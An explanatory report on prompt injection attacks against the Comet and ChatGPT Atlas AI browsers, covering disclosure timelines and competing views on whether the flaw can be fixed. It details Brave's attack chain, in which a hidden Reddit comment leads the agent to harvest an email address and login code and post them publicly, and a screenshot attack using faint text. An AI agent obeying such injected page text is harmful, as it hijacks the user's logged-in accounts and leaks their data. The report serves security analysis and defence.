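# Prompt injection exploits disclosed against Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas

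## How AI browsers work and what prompt injection is

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can read pages and act on them for the user. The assistant runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. It acts as an agent when it opens pages, clicks, types or sends messages. The best-known security problem of AI browsers is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. In 2025, security researchers used prompt injection against two AI browsers for the general public, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas.

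Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, released the Comet browser on 9 July 2025 to subscribers of a $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list, then made it free for everyone on 2 October, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost*. Perplexity promoted Comet's assistant as able to send an email or buy a product as well as answer questions, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched Atlas for macOS on 21 October 2025 and retired it as a separate product in August 2026. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), warned that instructions hidden in a web page or an email could override the agent's intended behaviour, and that the company's safeguards would not stop every attack.

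### From the click to the action

When a Comet user opens an article and clicks the summary button, the assistant appears in a panel at the right of the window, but its language model runs on Perplexity's servers, so the browser has to send the article there. Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, a security team's teardown of the browser, describes the process. Extensions that ship with Comet convert the page for the model, either into plain text with simple formatting marks or into an outline in which links, buttons and text boxes have reference numbers. This text and the user's request both go into the model's input. The software around the model then sends its replies to the panel and its requested actions to an extension, which carries them out in the live browser. For instance, an instruction to click a "submit" button reaches the extension as an instruction to click element 32.

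In August 2025, Comet's assistant could still use its other tools while summarizing a page, although summarizing should require only reading. Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed this in *Agentic Browser Security*. In the version that Zenity Labs examined, the agent's tools let it open and close tabs, go to any address the browser did not block, click, scroll, type and fill in forms.

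*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as a loop in which the software sends the current page to the model, the model returns one or more actions, and the software performs them and sends back the resulting page. Each pass can therefore bring in text written by someone the user has never heard of.

Atlas looked much the same to the user. Its chat panel automatically included the context of the open page, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog on launch day (Willison, 2025). ChatGPT could click and type only in a separate "agent mode", which OpenAI offered as a preview to paying users. The user could switch this mode on, or ChatGPT could ask whether to start using the browser. OpenAI had adapted the mode from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, reports that ChatGPT agent stopped for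 approval before sensitive operations, whereas Comet, once started, continued on its own.

### One stream of text

A language model processes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence includes the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page, and the model repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next. Nothing in that computation enforces a higher rank for the user's words than for the page's. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only the next token. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in a passage that Willison quotes, write that no mechanism exists to mark one token as more trusted than another.

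David C's title compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older problem that programmers did solve. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL, and programmers used to build those commands by pasting a visitor's input into a line of code. A visitor who typed code into a name field could delete a whole table. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database engine never executes the input. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) wished for a language model that also took instructions and data through separate channels. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

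Companies try to restore the separation. They can mark page text as untrusted before the model receives it, and they can train the model to give the user's instructions priority. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes "instruction hierarchy" research with this second aim. These measures make attacks harder, but the model only learns a tendency from examples. Unlike the database's rule, which does not depend on wording, that tendency can fail on wording that nobody anticipated.

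Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, but later credited a Twitter user with coining it four months before him (Willison, 2025). His example came from Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a taunt, which GPT-3 did. This is direct prompt injection, in which the person typing into the model supplies the text that overrides its instructions.

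In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no direct access to the victim's assistant puts instructions in a web page, email or image that the model will read during an ordinary task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tested it on systems including the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read and summarize the open page. Text on the page that was invisible to the user could steer the model. This weakness was documented more than two years before Comet's release. By 2025, browser assistants could also take actions as well as read and summarize pages.

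### A harmless example

Visitors to a small hotel's web page might read that the rooms are clean, breakfast ends at ten, and the street outside is noisy until late. Below that, the owner might have added a sentence in white text on the white background, asking AI assistants to leave out the noise and describe the hotel as quiet.

When the user clicks for a summary, converting the page to text removes the colours, so the white sentence looks like all the others. The model's input now contains the company's instructions, the request for a summary, three honest statements about a hotel, and a fourth sentence that reads like a note to whoever is writing the summary. If the model follows it, the panel shows a fluent paragraph about a clean, quiet hotel, and the user, who never saw the white sentence, has no particular reason to doubt it. The attacker does this without running code on anyone's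 computer. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a job applicant's CV includes an added instruction to recommend the applicant as the best candidate.

A model may well ignore an injected instruction, and trivial details can determine whether an attack succeeds. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), a security firm's account of its work for Perplexity, describes an injected message that worked only with its accidental typing errors. When the auditors corrected the spelling, the agent identified the message as fraudulent and did not act on it. But an attacker can keep trying variants until one works.

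Instead of the hotel owner's sentence, a page could contain one that asks the assistant to open the user's mailbox and copy something from it to another site. That sentence would enter the model by the same route, and the harm would depend on what the agent is able to do. The attacker doesn't need to own the page, because a comment under someone else's post can contain the instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forums among the places where such text may appear.

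### What a logged-in agent can reach

When someone signs in to a website, the site usually leaves a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with later requests so the site can match them to the account. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookies, so, as Hossen points out, its requests count as the user's own. In *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025), the MIT computer scientist Srini Devadas says that if attackers can trick the assistant, "it is as if you were tricked".

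Email is probably the most valuable account the agent can reach, because other services send login codes and password resets there. The agent can open the mailbox in a tab like any other page. It may also have a connector, which is a link the user has authorised between the assistant and an outside account. Zenity Labs found connectors in Comet for Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack, GitHub and several other services.

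A browser may store card details and fill them into forms, and a shop may keep a card on file for a returning customer. OpenAI barred Atlas's agent mode from accessing autofill data and saved passwords, according to the help page that Willison reproduced. This restriction does not cover cards kept by shops, so an agent in a signed-in account might still place an order without handling the card number. That is one reason OpenAI designed its agent to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase.

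Assistant memory consists of facts about the user that the assistant stores and reuses in later sessions. ChatGPT already had memories, and Atlas added optional "browser memories" of the sites a person had visited, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* treats as a separate store. Comet's assistant also had a memory, and Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* relays an attack in which the security company LayerX targeted it. Memory holds private information that an attacker may want to steal, and it can also keep an attacker's instructions and let them affect later sessions.

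Researchers use the term exfiltration for stealing a user's private data by sending it to a place the attacker can read. An agent can easily do this by posting the data as a public comment, or by visiting a web address on the attacker's server with the data written into the address.

Both companies blocked some actions with ordinary code, whose checks do not depend on how the model interprets a page. Comet's extension blocked addresses for the browser's own settings, its password manager and files on the user's computer. Atlas's agent mode could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent started without their cookies. None of these measures blocks the agent from ordinary websites where a user is signed in and wants it to work.

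Browsers have long had a same-origin policy, which stops code from one website reading data from another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. An agent gets past the policy because it reads one page and types into the next as the user would, and the policy has never stopped people from copying text between tabs. Security researchers call a program in this position a "confused deputy" because it holds one party's authority and takes directions from another.

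### How researchers report a flaw

Most of what outsiders know about these weaknesses comes from proofs of concept, which are demonstrations that researchers run with their own accounts and servers instead of on real victims. These demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often it does or whether criminals have tried it. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection on a significant scale.

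Researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw to the company privately and publish after the company has had time to fix it. Chaikin and Sahib write in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that they reported a flaw in Comet to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, gave notice of publication the next day, and published on 21 October. Publication does not prove that the company has issued a fix or that the fix works.

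Many companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of security flaws within a stated scope. OpenAI's programme offered money for prompt injections only when the finder showed a realistic route to exposing user data, so a trick like the hotel summary would not have earned anything. A company can also hire testers, as Perplexity did with Trail of Bits before Comet's launch. That audit took place in April 2025 but became public ten months later, so it appears near the end of this list of the main disclosures, which is ordered by publication date.

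- 20 August 2025: Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, Comet
- August 2025: Guardio, Comet
- October 2025: LayerX, Comet
- 21 October 2025: Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, Comet
- 21–23 October 2025: individual users on social media, Atlas
- October 2025: NeuralTrust, Atlas
- October 2025: LayerX, Atlas
- 22 December 2025: OpenAI, Atlas
- 20 February 2026: Trail of Bits, Comet
- 3 March 2026: Zenity, Comet

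## Three views of what the disclosures showed

Brave's researchers, Simon Willison and the security technologist Bruce Schneier think that the design of AI browsers is unsafe and that each exploit is another example of this. Perplexity has treated the reports as ordinary bugs in a new product, to find and fix like any other software company. OpenAI agrees with its critics that prompt injection will persist, but compares it to online scams, which companies can make harder to carry out even though they never disappear.

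### An unsafe design

The case against the design rests on three premises.

1. The language model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from the text of a page.
2. The agent acts with the user's own access to every site where the user is signed in.
3. Attackers adapt, so when one wording fails they try another.

If all of these hold, someone will eventually find text that makes the agent misuse its access, even if the developer blocks one particular wording.

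Schneier (2024) argued for the first premise in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, more than a year before either browser came out. He compared language models to the old telephone network, which carried its control tones on the same line as callers' voices. People who could play the right tones made free calls until the phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. Schneier sees no such fix for language models, because they are useful only if the text they take in changes what they do. An assistant could not summarize a page, for example, if the page's text had no effect on its output.

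Experiments also support this view. Willison (2026) describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models judge who wrote a piece of text largely by its style. Attacks written to resemble a model's private reasoning succeeded 61% of the time on average. When the researchers reworded the attacks to remove that resemblance but keep the meaning, the average fell to 10%. At least some of these attacks aimed to extract forbidden information rather than hijack a browser, but prompt injection relies on the same mistake about who wrote the text.

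Companies have more choice about the second premise. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs access to someone's email to summarize a Reddit discussion.

On the third view, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reviews earlier studies of defences that had looked robust against a fixed set of attacks. In one study, researchers got past 12 defences by adapting their attacks to each one, with methods ranging from automated search to human trial and error. In another, researchers got past all eight defences they tried. Most of this work concerned text-based defences, and researchers have tested fewer web-agent defences against adapted attacks.

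Willison argues that in application security, "99% is a failing grade". His *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* responds to an article in The Economist that told AI engineers to copy the Victorians, who built in extra strength because they could not trust their iron. But iron fails by chance, whereas an attacker looks for the weak point. If a filter stops 99 attacks out of 100, an attacker who finds the remaining one can reuse it on other people. Even an unskilled attacker who sent 100 different attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With 500 attempts, the chance would exceed 99%.

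*Building Browser Agents* (2025) similarly concludes that for agents with access to email, banking or company software, detecting attacks makes them less likely to succeed but does not eliminate this type of attack, and even a very small failure rate is unacceptable.

Willison instead proposes removing at least one part of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending data out. An agent that lacks any one of these cannot be used to steal data in this way, even if its model follows injected instructions. Willison thinks the means of sending data out is usually the easiest to remove.

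The members of this camp disagree about how much to give up. In their October report, Chaikin and Sahib call agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" until safety improves across the whole category of browsers, which leaves open the possibility of a safe one later. Willison is harsher in his post on their first report. He describes the entire concept of an agentic browser extension as probably "fatally flawed", and applies the proverb about people in glass houses to Brave, which is building its own agent, Leo. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

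The three premises support Brave's narrower conclusion better than Willison's. The argument largely doesn't cover an agent without the user's logins, so calling the whole idea flawed requires a further claim, perhaps that such an agent would not be worth having. Willison has also seen the appeal of an agent with logins. In December 2025 he let one use his signed-in account at Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, and it found a forgotten setting in under two minutes. He called the experience very positive but remained deeply sceptical of the category, and said he had watched the agent "like a hawk".

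The first premise is also less certain than some of its defenders suggest. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan call prompt injection an unsolvable problem. In the next paragraph they write that nobody knows how much of it is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them, or whether an immune model is possible. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better, because researchers have not shown that every future model must get confused as current ones do.

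### Bugs that companies find and fix

All complicated software ships with flaws, and it gets safer as researchers find them and the company fixes them. On this view, Comet in 2025 was a young product going through that process in public. Perplexity acknowledged Brave's first report and released an initial fix within two days. It had also paid Trail of Bits to attack the browser before launch, which suggests it wasn't ignoring the problem. The auditors found four techniques for extracting private information from a user's Gmail.

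Perplexity stated its position most bluntly in November 2025, in a quarrel with the browser-security firm SquareX. SquareX had found an interface in Comet that could run commands on the user's computer, and used it to launch ransomware. The quarrel was about this interface, not prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports that Perplexity called the scenario "contrived" and the work "fake security research". Perplexity also said that it knew of no attacks aimed at Comet users and that it worked with researchers to find and patch potential vulnerabilities.

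Perplexity mainly objected that a person would have to turn on developer mode and load the malware by hand to reproduce the attack, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. SquareX did not deny doing this, but told Help Net Security, for *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* (2025), that loading a fake extension was only one way to reach the interface. Other routes would need less from the user, but the attacker would have to hijack one of Comet's extensions or break into Perplexity's systems. Perplexity nevertheless changed Comet to block the method, "out of an abundance of caution". The demonstration therefore showed how much damage a compromised extension could do, but provided much less evidence of how an attacker would compromise one.

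Some flaws in AI products do have clean fixes. In 2026 Ayush Paul found a way to make Anthropic's Claude chatbot leak what it remembered about a user. The chatbot could follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site where it spelled out the user's name by following one link per letter. Anthropic closed this route with an ordinary rule in code that stopped the chatbot from following those links, without having to make the model harder to trick.

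Patching may still work even if the flaws have a deep cause. Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, traces buffer overflows and code injection to the poor separation of code and data. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's input overruns the memory set aside for it and can run as code. For decades, programmers have fixed such flaws one at a time while adding general protections that make the rest harder to exploit.

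Prompt injection differs from conventional software bugs in how well a fix can be verified. A programmer who corrects a buffer overflow can explain why the code is now safe, but a company that trains its model to ignore one kind of hidden message can report only that the model ignored the messages in its tests. Brave retested Comet the day after Perplexity's initial fix and found that the fix was incomplete.

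### A permanent risk to manage

OpenAI accepts much of the critics' first premise. The day after Atlas came out, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). Two months later, OpenAI wrote that the problem, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

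OpenAI argues that Atlas can be safe to use even though prompt injection is unsolved. People fall for fraudulent emails every day, but few conclude that email should not exist. Companies filter messages, warn users, and watch for new tricks and shut them down, and most people get by. OpenAI proposed to treat Atlas the same way. It trained the model to resist attacks, added other safeguards, looked for new attacks before criminals found them, and responded quickly when one got through. Its stated aim was to keep making attacks harder and more expensive. On this reasoning, what matters is the total harm, which depends on how many people an attack reaches before the company stops it, how often it works on them, and how much each victim loses. OpenAI can reduce all three without eliminating any of them.

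This is a serious answer to the 99% argument, which shows that some attack will succeed but not how many people it will hurt. Willison accepted part of this answer. Because OpenAI ran the service centrally, it could look for attacks across all its users, and he liked the idea that a new attack would work for only a short time. But he still worried about the people it would affect in that time. He also thought "defence in depth", meaning several imperfect safeguards layered together, could give a false sense of security. And he objected that OpenAI was asking ordinary users to judge when an agent could safely use their accounts.

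The comparison with scams is imperfect because a scammer has to persuade each victim separately, and people differ in what they fall for. Atlas users all relied on much the same agent, so a message that worked against one user's agent had a good chance of working against others. One update could also protect all of them at once. Schneier and Raghavan consider current models far easier to trick than people. They give the example of a fast-food worker, who would never hand over the cash drawer just because a customer's order included an instruction to do so.

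Outside experts doubted that testing could solve the basic problem. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido said that automated attack-hunting catches obvious failures but doesn't change "the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He wanted much clearer limits on what the agent may do and whose instructions it should follow.

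Later results give OpenAI's general approach some support, although they come from other products. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on a Claude model, and trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that the labs' training had made attacks much harder, but he still would not use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. The test covered only the kinds of attack those people thought of, and a more sophisticated attacker might think of another.

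OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics' position. In June 2026 it began offering ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which restricts the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data to an attacker. Willison praised the mode because the restriction does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. He also pointed out that its existence implied that ChatGPT's default settings gave no robust protection against a determined attacker.

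### What each party stands to gain

Brave says its browser has nearly 100 million users, and its agent will compete with Comet's. LayerX, Guardio, NeuralTrust and SquareX sell protection, so alarming demonstrations also help them attract customers. Perplexity sells Comet, and OpenAI sold subscriptions that unlocked Atlas's agent mode. Willison and Schneier sell no AI browser, but both have argued publicly for years that prompt injection is unsolved, so they have a small reputational stake in there being no simple solution.

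When people have an interest in a claim, it is worth checking, because they are likely to make it whether or not it is true. But their interest does not make the claim false. Brave's attack on Comet would have worked or failed in the same way if a university had published it. Interests probably have more effect on what people choose to publish. For example, a security firm has little reason to announce its failed attacks, and a browser company has little reason to dwell on a failed patch.

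Some claims are easier to check than others. Other researchers can rerun a demonstration on the same version of the browser, and SquareX said that three outsiders had reproduced its attack. Perplexity's statement that it knew of no attacks on Comet users is harder to test, since outsiders cannot search the company's records and a victim may never notice an attack. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas. This claim reflects well on Brave, and OpenAI is in the best position to confirm it.

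OpenAI's account deserves more weight because the company had a commercial interest in describing prompt injection as solved and didn't. But telling customers that a flaw is permanent also lowers what they can demand of the company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which doesn't sell a browser, supports OpenAI's account by reaching a similar view. In a public comment, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the centre's conclusion that removing prompt injection entirely may be impossible.

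### Where the views part

The researchers attacked their own accounts, and Perplexity counts the lack of known victims in its favour. In an essay that Willison discusses, the security researcher Johann Rehberger warns that organizations mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, and he compares this to the thinking before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Real attackers have used prompt injection elsewhere. In early 2026, someone exploited a weakness in Cline, a coding tool, through an attack that began with an instruction in the title of a bug report. The attacker published an unauthorized version of the software, but it did little damage.

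The parties also disagree about how much the user had to do. Perplexity's complaint about developer mode is a good objection to SquareX's demonstration, but it doesn't apply to Brave's first attack, in which the user only clicked a button to summarize a page.

Chaikin and Sahib trace their attacks to a single cause: the browser can take powerful actions but does not keep trusted requests separate from untrusted web content. If they are right, the ten disclosures may all describe the same flaw. If the causes differ, each flaw may need its own fix, and fixing one would be little evidence that the others are fixed.

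Perplexity and SquareX also disagreed about what counts as a vulnerability. Perplexity described SquareX's scenario as, at most, a risk of people being tricked into installing malware. SquareX thought such a powerful interface was dangerous however an attacker reached it. A similar disagreement arises whenever an agent does something harmful while every part of the browser works as intended.

The three views differ most in their predictions about how well fixes will last. If the disclosures were mainly ordinary bugs, successful attacks should become rare as the products mature. If the design is at fault, researchers should keep getting through after each patch with new wordings of the same trick. OpenAI's position also allows for new attacks, but they should take more effort to find and do less damage before the company stops them.

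## Brave's reports: hidden text that took over a Comet user's account

Brave found its first flaw in Comet while working on Leo, the assistant in its own browser. The company wanted Leo to carry out requests such as booking a flight, so its security staff studied how existing agents handled web pages. On 25 July 2025, sixteen days after Comet's release, Artem Chaikin found that text in a web page could take control of Comet's assistant. Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity the same day.

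When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet put part of that page into the language model's input without separating it from the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib's proof of concept exploited this with a single Reddit comment, which gave an attacker what they needed to sign in to the victim's Perplexity account.

Perplexity already knew of similar attacks. In the audit before launch, Trail of Bits had used web pages to make the agent collect the contents of a Gmail mailbox and send them to an address the auditors controlled. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's attack got into a Gmail mailbox about two weeks after launch, so Perplexity had closed at most some of the gaps.

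### From a Reddit comment to a login code

The attack began with a Reddit comment in which the researchers had hidden instructions to the assistant behind a spoiler tag. The tag covers text until a reader clicks on it. People often use it for the endings of films, so a covered comment doesn't look suspicious. The covered text was still part of the page, and Comet passed it to the model with the rest.

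An attacker needs only a Reddit account to do this. Websites usually protect readers from hostile comments by preventing comments from running as code. That protection did not help here, because the comment was ordinary text that had no effect until a language model read it. The comment's position may have mattered, because Comet sent the model only part of the page and might have left out a comment far down a long thread.

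The victim then only had to open the post in Comet and click the button to summarize the page. Browsers normally require the user's permission before a website can use their camera or location, but Comet in effect treated this one click as permission for everything the assistant did next.

The assistant first opened the account page on Perplexity's website and read the user's email address. This worked only if the user was signed in to Perplexity, which was likely because in July 2025 Perplexity offered Comet only to subscribers and some people from its waiting list.

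The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, normally prevents one site from reading another in this way. Even if the comment had run code on Reddit, the browser would not have let that code read the Perplexity page. A site can use cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) to name other sites that may read its data, but Perplexity would have had no reason to name Reddit.

Both rules restrict code in web pages, and the attack used none. The assistant opened the account page just as the user could have, and the email address entered the model's input along with the rest of the page. Chaikin and Sahib call the rules "effectively useless" against such an attack.

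To sign in as the victim, the attacker also needed a one-time password, a short code that Perplexity emails to anyone who enters their address in its login form. The assistant had to request one, but a website does not normally show a login form to someone who has already signed in. The researchers got around this by adding a full stop to the end of Perplexity's domain name.

A complete domain name ends in a dot, which people almost always leave out, so Perplexity's website loads with or without a dot after "ai". But the browser treats the two spellings as different domains and, as a protection, does not send cookies from one to the other. At the dotted address, the website received no cookie showing that the user had signed in, so it offered the login form the attacker needed. The assistant entered the email address it had just read, and Perplexity sent the code.

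Many websites also check that a request comes from one of their own pages. They do this to stop cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attack in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request to another site. The assistant would have passed such a check because it was using the real form on Perplexity's website.

Next, the assistant opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code. An attacker who knows a person's email address can request a one-time password, but normally can't read it without access to the mailbox. Here the assistant had that access, so entering the correct code no longer showed that the user was the one signing in.

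Finally, the assistant posted the email address and the code as a reply to the original comment. The user must have been signed in to Reddit, which doesn't accept comments from anonymous visitors. Company networks often block or flag data going to unfamiliar servers, but this data went to a popular website that the user was already visiting. One of Chaikin and Sahib's proposed safeguards would require Comet to get the user's approval before posting a message. With that safeguard, the user could have stopped the attack at this step.

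The attacker could then read the reply and sign in to Perplexity as the victim. They would have to be quick, because one-time passwords usually expire within minutes. The reply was also public, so anyone else reading the thread could have used the password first.

### What the demonstration established

The attack required the victim to be signed in to Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit in the same browser, with a Perplexity account that used that Gmail address. An early Comet user could plausibly meet these conditions, but the demonstration does not show how many did. Chaikin and Sahib do not report how often the attack worked or how many wordings they tried before one succeeded.

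Those gaps affect estimates of how many people were at risk. They matter less for whether Comet had a serious flaw, because one successful run was enough to show that it did. The user had visited a well-known website and used one of the browser's main features, which was not careless by the standards of ordinary browsing.

The attacker could probably have reached something more valuable than the Perplexity account. An assistant that can fetch Perplexity's login code from Gmail can presumably fetch codes that other services send by email. Chaikin and Sahib list bank accounts, corporate systems and cloud storage among the possible targets, but they did not demonstrate attacks on any of these. Some would have been harder to attack. For example, this sequence would have failed against a bank that sends its codes to the customer's phone, unless the customer was already signed in.

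No attacks of this kind on real users were known, according to *Perplexity's Comet AI browser could expose your data to attackers* (2025), a news article dated the day after Brave's report came out.

### Four weeks of fixes and retests

Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and released its first fix that day. On 28 July Brave tested Comet again, found the fix incomplete, and sent Perplexity more details. On 11 August Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. On 13 August Brave ran what it called its final test, and the flaw appeared to be patched. Brave published its report on 20 August, 26 days after first contacting Perplexity.

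According to SQ Magazine's *Comet browser security flaw exposed user data*, Brave first reported the flaw on 11 August, which would have given Perplexity much less time to respond. In Brave's own timeline, Brave gave notice of publication on that date. Brave's dates are more likely to be right, because it sent the reports and because the fix and retest took place in July.

After publishing its report, Brave tested Comet again and found that Perplexity still hadn't "fully mitigated the kind of attack described here". Brave added this finding to the report and reported the problem to Perplexity again. The update has no date, but the news article of 21 August already quotes it. Unless someone revised that article later, Brave found the remaining weakness within about a day of saying publicly that the flaw seemed to be fixed.

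Perplexity might have blocked the original comment but not a reworded one, which would explain why the same team got opposite results a week apart. Brave's phrase "the kind of attack" best fits this explanation, since it suggests something other than an exact repeat. Alternatively, a later change to Comet may have undone the fix.

The result on 13 August could also have been luck. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack can fail several times and then work. In October 2025, Opera investigated a similar attack that Brave had found in its AI browser, Opera Neon, and Opera's staff could reproduce it only 10% of the time. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. A tester would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

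Chaikin and Sahib do not say how many attempts they made in any of their tests. The test on 13 August is therefore weak evidence that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, since an attack that fails a few times may still work. They were suitably cautious in writing that it "appears to be patched". The retest after publication is stronger evidence, because a single success shows that the attack is still possible.

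### Perplexity's reply

Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communications, told CNET that "this vulnerability is fixed." According to SQ Magazine, Dwyer said this after Brave's report and added that Perplexity had "a pretty robust bounty program" and had worked directly with Brave to identify and repair the flaw.

Dwyer's statement shows that Perplexity accepted the flaw as real and credited Brave with discovering it. The company did not call the demonstration contrived, as it would call SquareX's in November. Brave's timeline supports the claim that the two companies cooperated, at least in that Brave sent Perplexity more details after the first fix failed.

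The statement is much weaker evidence that the fix worked. Dwyer did not say, at least in the quotes the press published, what Perplexity had changed or how it had tested the change. "This vulnerability" could mean the exact sequence in Brave's demonstration or the broader weakness that let a web page direct the assistant. If Dwyer meant the exact sequence, Dwyer and Brave may both have been right, because Perplexity could have stopped the original comment from working while other comments still worked.

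Alternatively, Perplexity may have changed Comet again between Brave's second report and Dwyer's statement, in which case the statement could have been true in the broader sense when Dwyer made it. But Brave's report includes no later test that confirms this, and its last result is that the attack still worked in some form.

Willison wrote on 25 August that someone had later defeated Perplexity's fixes and that the vulnerability remained. He was relying on Brave's update, so the evidence that the fix failed comes only from Brave, which was developing a competing agent. However, Brave had previously reported that the flaw seemed to be patched, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to embarrass a rival.

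In some ways, this episode fits the view that prompt injection is an ordinary bug. Brave's researchers reported the flaw privately, Perplexity responded within two days, and each round of testing led to more work. But a programmer who corrects ordinary code can explain why it should now be safe, and neither company explained this for the repaired Comet. Brave could only test the repair by continuing to attack the browser.

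### Faint text in a screenshot

Comet let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. In Brave's next report on Comet, on 1 October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib said that an attacker could hide instructions in an image on the page, using text so close in colour to the background that people would not notice it. They used faint light blue text on a yellow background.

This works because software can recover letters that have too little contrast for a person to make out. A computer stores every pixel as numbers, and two colours that look almost the same to a person still have different numbers. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into ordinary text, but they could not be sure because Perplexity does not publish Comet's source code. Whatever the method, the words reached the language model with nothing separating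 them from the user's question.

In the demonstration, as Willison describes it, the page showed a picture of a yellow wall with weathered wooden shutters. When the user asked who the author was, the assistant read the attached image, found the hidden instructions and followed them. It opened the user's Perplexity account page, found the user's email address, and leaked it by visiting another website with the email address in the URL.

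The October screenshot attack required the user to do more than the August attack. The August attack worked on any page where the attacker could leave a comment, and the user only had to click a summary button, an everyday action in an AI browser. In October, the user had to take a screenshot that included the doctored image and then ask a question about it. Fewer people would do this by chance, although an attacker might encourage it by publishing a picture people would want to ask about.

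On the other hand, the image was harder to block with a simple filter. A company can scan a page's text for suspicious instructions, or remove hidden text, before sending the rest to the model, but neither measure catches words that exist only as pixels. A cautious user might even think a screenshot is safer than a summary, since it seems to contain only what is visible on the screen.

The demonstrated harm was also smaller in October, when the attack revealed an email address, than in August, when it produced everything an attacker needed to take over an account. But both times the assistant began by opening the Perplexity account page and copying the address from it. This suggests that Perplexity's work in August focused on what reached the model, or on how the model responded to it. If Perplexity had instead stopped the assistant from opening the account page during unrelated tasks, the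 October attack would have failed too, even though its instructions arrived in an image.

It is unclear whether Perplexity fixed the screenshot flaw. Brave's timeline for the August report includes Perplexity's acknowledgement, a first fix and several retests, but the October timeline lists only the report, the notice on 2 October and the publication on 21 October. Willison also couldn't tell from Brave's post whether Perplexity had done anything about the flaw. Perplexity may have changed its software without telling Brave.

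The uncertainty mattered more because Perplexity had made Comet free on the day Brave notified the company. By the time the screenshot attack became public, anyone could have downloaded the browser.

On 22 October, the day after Brave's report, Perplexity's security team published a post called *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Comet*, which described prompt injection as "an unsolved problem across the industry", as PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports. That is close to OpenAI's position. The post also set out new defences for Comet. In August, Dwyer had spoken of one vulnerability that the company had found and repaired. The post doesn't contradict that statement, but it makes it hard to read "fixed" as covering prompt injection in general.

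### The same weakness in Fellou and Opera Neon

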